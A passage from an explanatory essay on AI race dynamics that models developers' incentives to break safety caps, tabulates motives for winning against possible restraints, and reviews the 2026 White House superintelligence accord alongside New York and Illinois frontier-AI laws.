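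Developers who badly want to win have more reason to break a cap. Suppose cheating would raise A's chance of winning from 50 to 75 per cent. Cheating gains A about 0.04 if it values the rival's success at 0.9, but about 0.21 if it values that success at only 0.2, and the expected penalty would then have to be nearly six times as large to deter it. Fines may not deter the most determined developers, and inspectors would need the power to shut down data centres. A government can do this only on its own territory, so a cap on foreign rivals would require an international agreement.

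The main motives for winning therefore call for different restraints:

| Why someone wants to win | Sharing profits, fees and liability | Trades | Enforced cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Effective, except that liability can't deter extinction | Fairly easy | Effective |
| Fear of a rival's victory | Little effect | Possible if the rival accepts limits on how it uses AI | Effective if it also binds the rival |
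| A creed, such as successionism | Little effect | Possible if both sides can have much of what they want | Needs strict enforcement |
| Rank | Little effect | Difficult if the other side gains more | Easier to accept if it keeps everyone's position the same |

### The White House accord and the state laws

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) objects that no public authority receives the reports or can punish anyone. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

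On 3 December, Trump's AI task force and the companies set deadlines for four of the accord's main goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) adds that standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January. The deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, but the accord has no penalty for missing them. It also doesn't limit speed, so in Gan's model each laboratory gains as much as before from hurrying. The audits could still reduce the risk if they lead companies to take more care.

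Two state laws go further because they are binding. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A $1 million fine is one two-millionth of the value of a $2 trillion company, so bad publicity may be the stronger deterrent. Illinois has the first state law to require annual independent audits of such developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

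None of these duties caps the risk a developer may take. A developer with B's values could publish its safety framework, pass its audits, honestly estimate the risk at 20 per cent and still go ahead. Audits could still make a later cap easier to enforce, and if rivals could see each other's results, they would find it harder to hide a lead. The accord's audits do little to reveal such leads as long as the results go only to each company's own board.
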